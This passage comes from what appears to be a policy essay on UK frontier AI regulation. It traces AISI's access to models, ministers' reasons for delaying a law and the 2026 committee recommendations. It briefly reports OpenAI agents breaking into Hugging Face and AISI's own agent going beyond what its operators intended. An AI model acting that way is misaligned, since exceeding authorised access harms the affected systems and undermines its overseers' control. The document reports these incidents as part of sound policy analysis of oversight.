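On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (Reuters, via The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A day later the Cabinet Office, which now spoke for the government on AI, said AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between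 the two newspaper reports. AISI probably went without some models for longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

A gap of a few weeks can matter a great deal, because testing before release is meant to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still fix them, and a developer may have only weeks between finishing a model and selling it. AISI's experts had the skills and the equipment, but they could not close the gap without the consent of two companies and, it turned out, the White House.

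Supporters of legislating first can fairly use the episode to show that hiring experts is not enough. It is less clear that a British access law would have solved the problem. The simplest such law would cover models offered to British customers, so it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A broader law might have demanded the model anyway, but this would have conflicted with a request from Anthropic's own government, and Anthropic could have avoided the conflict by keeping the model out of Britain for longer.

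A statute would have helped in more ordinary cases, such as those of 2024, when companies did not provide models even though Washington had not instructed them to hold back. It might also have helped a little in September 2026, because a company that wanted to sell to British banks and hospitals could have told the White House that it would lose customers if there was a delay. Diplomacy eventually restored access. AISI's reputation may have helped the diplomats, since the Americans had more reason to share models with a partner who could find flaws in them, but the available accounts do not include the White House's reasons for changing its mind.

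The White House's position was also changing. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Incident reporting would have been one of the easiest duties for Britain to write into law in 2023. Three years later, a US administration that had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements was asking for it before Britain did.

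### Reasons for delay after the experts arrived

The Conservatives had little time to show what they would do with their new experts. Sunak called an election in May 2024, the month AISI reported its first 30 researchers. Labour won that July. In the King's Speech two weeks later, the government was more tentative than Labour's manifesto had been, and said only that it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers introduced no bill that year.

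Later explanations for the delay had little to do with expertise. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the same newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wanted a more comprehensive bill that also covered copyright. Copyright in training data is a hard problem, and not one that AISI's virologists and security researchers could have solved.

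Kyle had also begun to describe AISI in a way that set it apart from regulation. When he renamed it in February 2025, he said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and would work with companies to test models rather than judge bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). This made sense for a research institute. But the government had promised technical tools "for governance and regulation" in AISI's 2023 founding document, and there was still no regulation of frontier developers to use them in.

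The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that a plan for compulsory testing had lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. Of all the decisions after 2023, this is probably the strongest evidence against the shortage of experts as an explanation for the delay, because compulsory testing was the duty that depended most on specialists, and AISI had them by then. The shortage may still have been a good reason not to make testing compulsory in 2023.

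By September Andy Burnham was prime minister, and the summer's incidents had revived the argument. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

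In a statement to Parliament three days later, Narayan said the government had committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and to a team that could respond to incidents involving agents, and was taking the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament. The bill mainly covers organisations that provide essential services, such as energy and transport, and obliges them to manage cyber risks, including those from AI. It can require a hospital to defend itself against a dangerous model, which is different from requiring the model's developer to test it. The statement did not promise a law on frontier developers.

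Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote in reply to Liam Byrne, chair of a second Commons committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not mention a shortage of experts as an obstacle. In October he went slightly further and said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office added that it would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. If that happens, part of the lightest duty in the minimal bill would become law about three years after Sunak's speech.

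Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was advice in October 2026, but the minimal bill would have made it an order backed by a penalty.

His speech did contain a version of the 2023 argument about expertise. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution had achieved little "because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In 1833 Britain therefore created a factory inspectorate, with only four inspectors. Narayan concluded that government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. Huber and McCarty's theory of weak administrators leads to much the same conclusion.

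But the factory inspectorate is a better precedent for legislating before the experts are in place. Parliament created it through the Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours, appointed four inspectors to enforce the limits and gave them the power to enter mills. The inspectors learned the job by doing it, and Parliament amended the law as they reported its faults. With AI, the government hired a hundred experts first and then spent three years deciding whether to give them a legal right of access.

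The government's plans still call for expertise, but for a different task, responding to a crisis. The Cabinet Office said that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, and that dealing with one "will require the development of new expertise and capabilities". The shortage of people who can do this work is real, but a government can address it while it legislates.

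By the end of November the main reason for delay was that the government wanted international agreement first. Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, had already reported in October that the government was preparing to call for international regulation.

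This argument is respectable and close to the one Gill and Shepley made in 2023. The autumn's trouble over access strengthened it by showing how much testing American models depends on the American government. But it is not an argument about expertise. If anything, AISI's experts would let British negotiators propose rules that someone could check.

Ministers gave at least four reasons for delay between 2024 and 2026: keeping in step with Washington, adding copyright to the bill, relying on existing cyber security law and seeking international agreement first. A shortage of AI experts was not prominent among them. It could still have been a real reason for delay in 2023. Sunak's ministers and Labour's were different people, and Sunak's might have legislated in 2025 if they had won the election. The shortage may also have been one of several obstacles, in which case hiring experts might not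 have been enough to produce a law. But the record rules out, or nearly rules out, the simple version of the hire-first case, in which a government short of experts recruits them and then writes the law.

AISI's success may have made a law less urgent for ministers. Whenever MPs asked what the government was doing about dangerous models, it could point to an admired institute. Narayan's September statement did this, citing AISI under the claim that the government was "already acting". An institute meant to prepare for regulation can gradually become a substitute for it without anyone deciding that it should. This effect can't be tested properly, because nobody knows what Britain would have done without AISI. If this happened, it is a drawback of hiring first that the waiting test omits, because the test assumes that a law eventually passes.

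### What two committees recommended in 2026

Parliament's committees had lost patience by the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reported first. It found that the existing law on AI was "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, September 2026). Its examples included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. It also thought developers were too free to pass legal liability on to the businesses that used their systems. It wanted an oversight body for the whole AI supply chain, one "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) put it in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

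The harms on this list are mostly the ones Mittelstadt had in mind when he answered Sunak in 2023, and a regulator can tackle them without frontier researchers. So neither AISI's growth nor the lack of it in 2023 was going to decide this part of AI policy.

The second report is closer to the question of frontier models. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, followed a hearing in October at which the committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from four large developers, and finally from AISI and senior officials. The MPs agreed their report on 10 November, four weeks after that hearing. They identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. Among them were:

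- no statutory power to obtain models for testing
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a release
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too few safeguards for irreversible releases
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The first three gaps correspond to duties in the minimal bill that ministers could have introduced in November 2023, though a list of gaps is much easier to write than a bill, and the MPs could draw on three years of AISI's work and a summer of alarming incidents. None of the ten gaps is a shortage of experts. The committee treats AISI's access to talent as something the country has and might lose. It says the UK needs to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier, and that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. By the committee's account, the UK needs both skills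 and powers, and in 2026 it lacks the powers.

The report credits voluntary cooperation with making AISI's work possible, but says it cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public body disagree about whether a model is safe. The third limit has had less attention than the first. If AISI tested a model and thought it dangerous but the developer's own team disagreed, more expertise would help AISI argue its case, but the developer would still decide what to do.

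The first gap on the committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Experts can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon, but they cannot say how much help the public should tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits. The committee wants the government to make that decision and be accountable to Parliament for it. No amount of hiring at AISI would have settled this question, although the government of 2023 had suggested that a better understanding of models would show it what the law should contain.

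The committee also recognised a limit to what Britain can do, because American and Chinese companies outside its jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, but it did not conclude that domestic law should wait. Its recommendations deal mainly with steps the government could take at home in the short and medium term, and it opened a separate call for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Burnham would put the international principles first, whereas the committee was prepared to work on domestic and international measures at the same time.

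### Whether AISI should become the regulator

If Parliament creates enforceable duties, the job of enforcing them could go to AISI, to an existing regulator such as Ofcom or to a new body. The summary of *Guardrails for growth* describes AISI as "not a regulator" and does not name a body to enforce the duties it recommends. The choice is difficult because giving the powers to a second body might split a small pool of experts, while giving them to AISI might deter the companies whose cooperation it relies on.

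How badly a new regulator would split the pool of specialists depends on who tests the models. A regulator with its own testing team would need all 45 of the specialists guessed at for the minimal bill, a number equal to almost half of AISI's technical staff in October 2026. It would compete with AISI for the same people, much as AISI has already drawn staff from the EU AI Office. But 30 of the 45 would test models, and another ten would advise on stop orders. If AISI kept both jobs and gave the regulator its results, the regulator would need only about five specialists, enough to run the register, read incident reports and notice when a developer's answers did not make sense. Most of its other staff would be investigators, caseworkers and lawyers, and AISI has none of those to spare.

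So a second body would do little damage if it did not duplicate AISI's laboratories, though it would still add to AISI's workload because a regulator's requests, unlike research, come with legal deadlines. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They propose relying more on private testing firms, with AISI helping to set requirements and the UK Accreditation Service certifying firms that meet them. That could spread the work and might also fill the committee's gap on independent checks. But a firm that developers pay to test their models has a reason to please them, and the new firms would recruit from the same small group of people.

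The worry that legal powers would reduce cooperation is harder to measure. Companies now show AISI things that no law requires them to show, and their engineers can talk to its researchers without a lawyer present, which would change if a conversation could lead to a fine. Mätzler noticed that the EU AI Office had moved from informal cooperation to formal requests. This may be an early sign of the same effect, but it was a change in the regulator's manner and is weak evidence of how much companies will hold back.

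However, voluntary cooperation has been patchy. Several companies failed to provide models in 2024, and the arrangement broke down for a time in 2026. Developers also benefit from working with AISI, which finds flaws in their models before customers or attackers do and can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's knowledge. They would have reason to keep those benefits even if another part of the state could fine them. Britain's experience with medicines is also mildly reassuring, because ministers planned to keep the voluntary committee's staff when licensing became compulsory.

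In aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch works out why an aircraft crashed, while a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, makes and enforces safety rules. The investigators are not there to assign blame, and the law limits the disclosure of what witnesses tell them, which makes pilots and engineers more willing to talk. Parliament could do something similar for AI by letting the regulator use AISI's findings to stop a dangerous release, but not to fine a company for an honest mistake it had disclosed.

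The protection would be incomplete. A developer that challenged a stop order in court would demand to see AISI's evidence and question the people who produced it. After the first such case, every company would see AISI as part of the enforcement system. That might be tolerable if stop orders were as rare as they ought to be. The problem would be much worse under licensing, where AISI's results could decide whether each model was approved.

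Independence is a further reason to keep the two apart. The state's AI experts work closely with AI companies and sometimes join them. In her September letter, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Neither arrangement is improper in itself, but a regulator with its own budget would find it easier to refuse an AI company than would officials whose colleagues depend on that company's credits.

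When AISI's own agent went beyond what its operators intended, AISI investigated itself and, to its credit, published the results. If it also enforced the rules on incidents, it would be both the regulator and one of the organisations that had exceeded a safe limit that summer. A small separate body could require AISI to report its incidents on the same terms as OpenAI.
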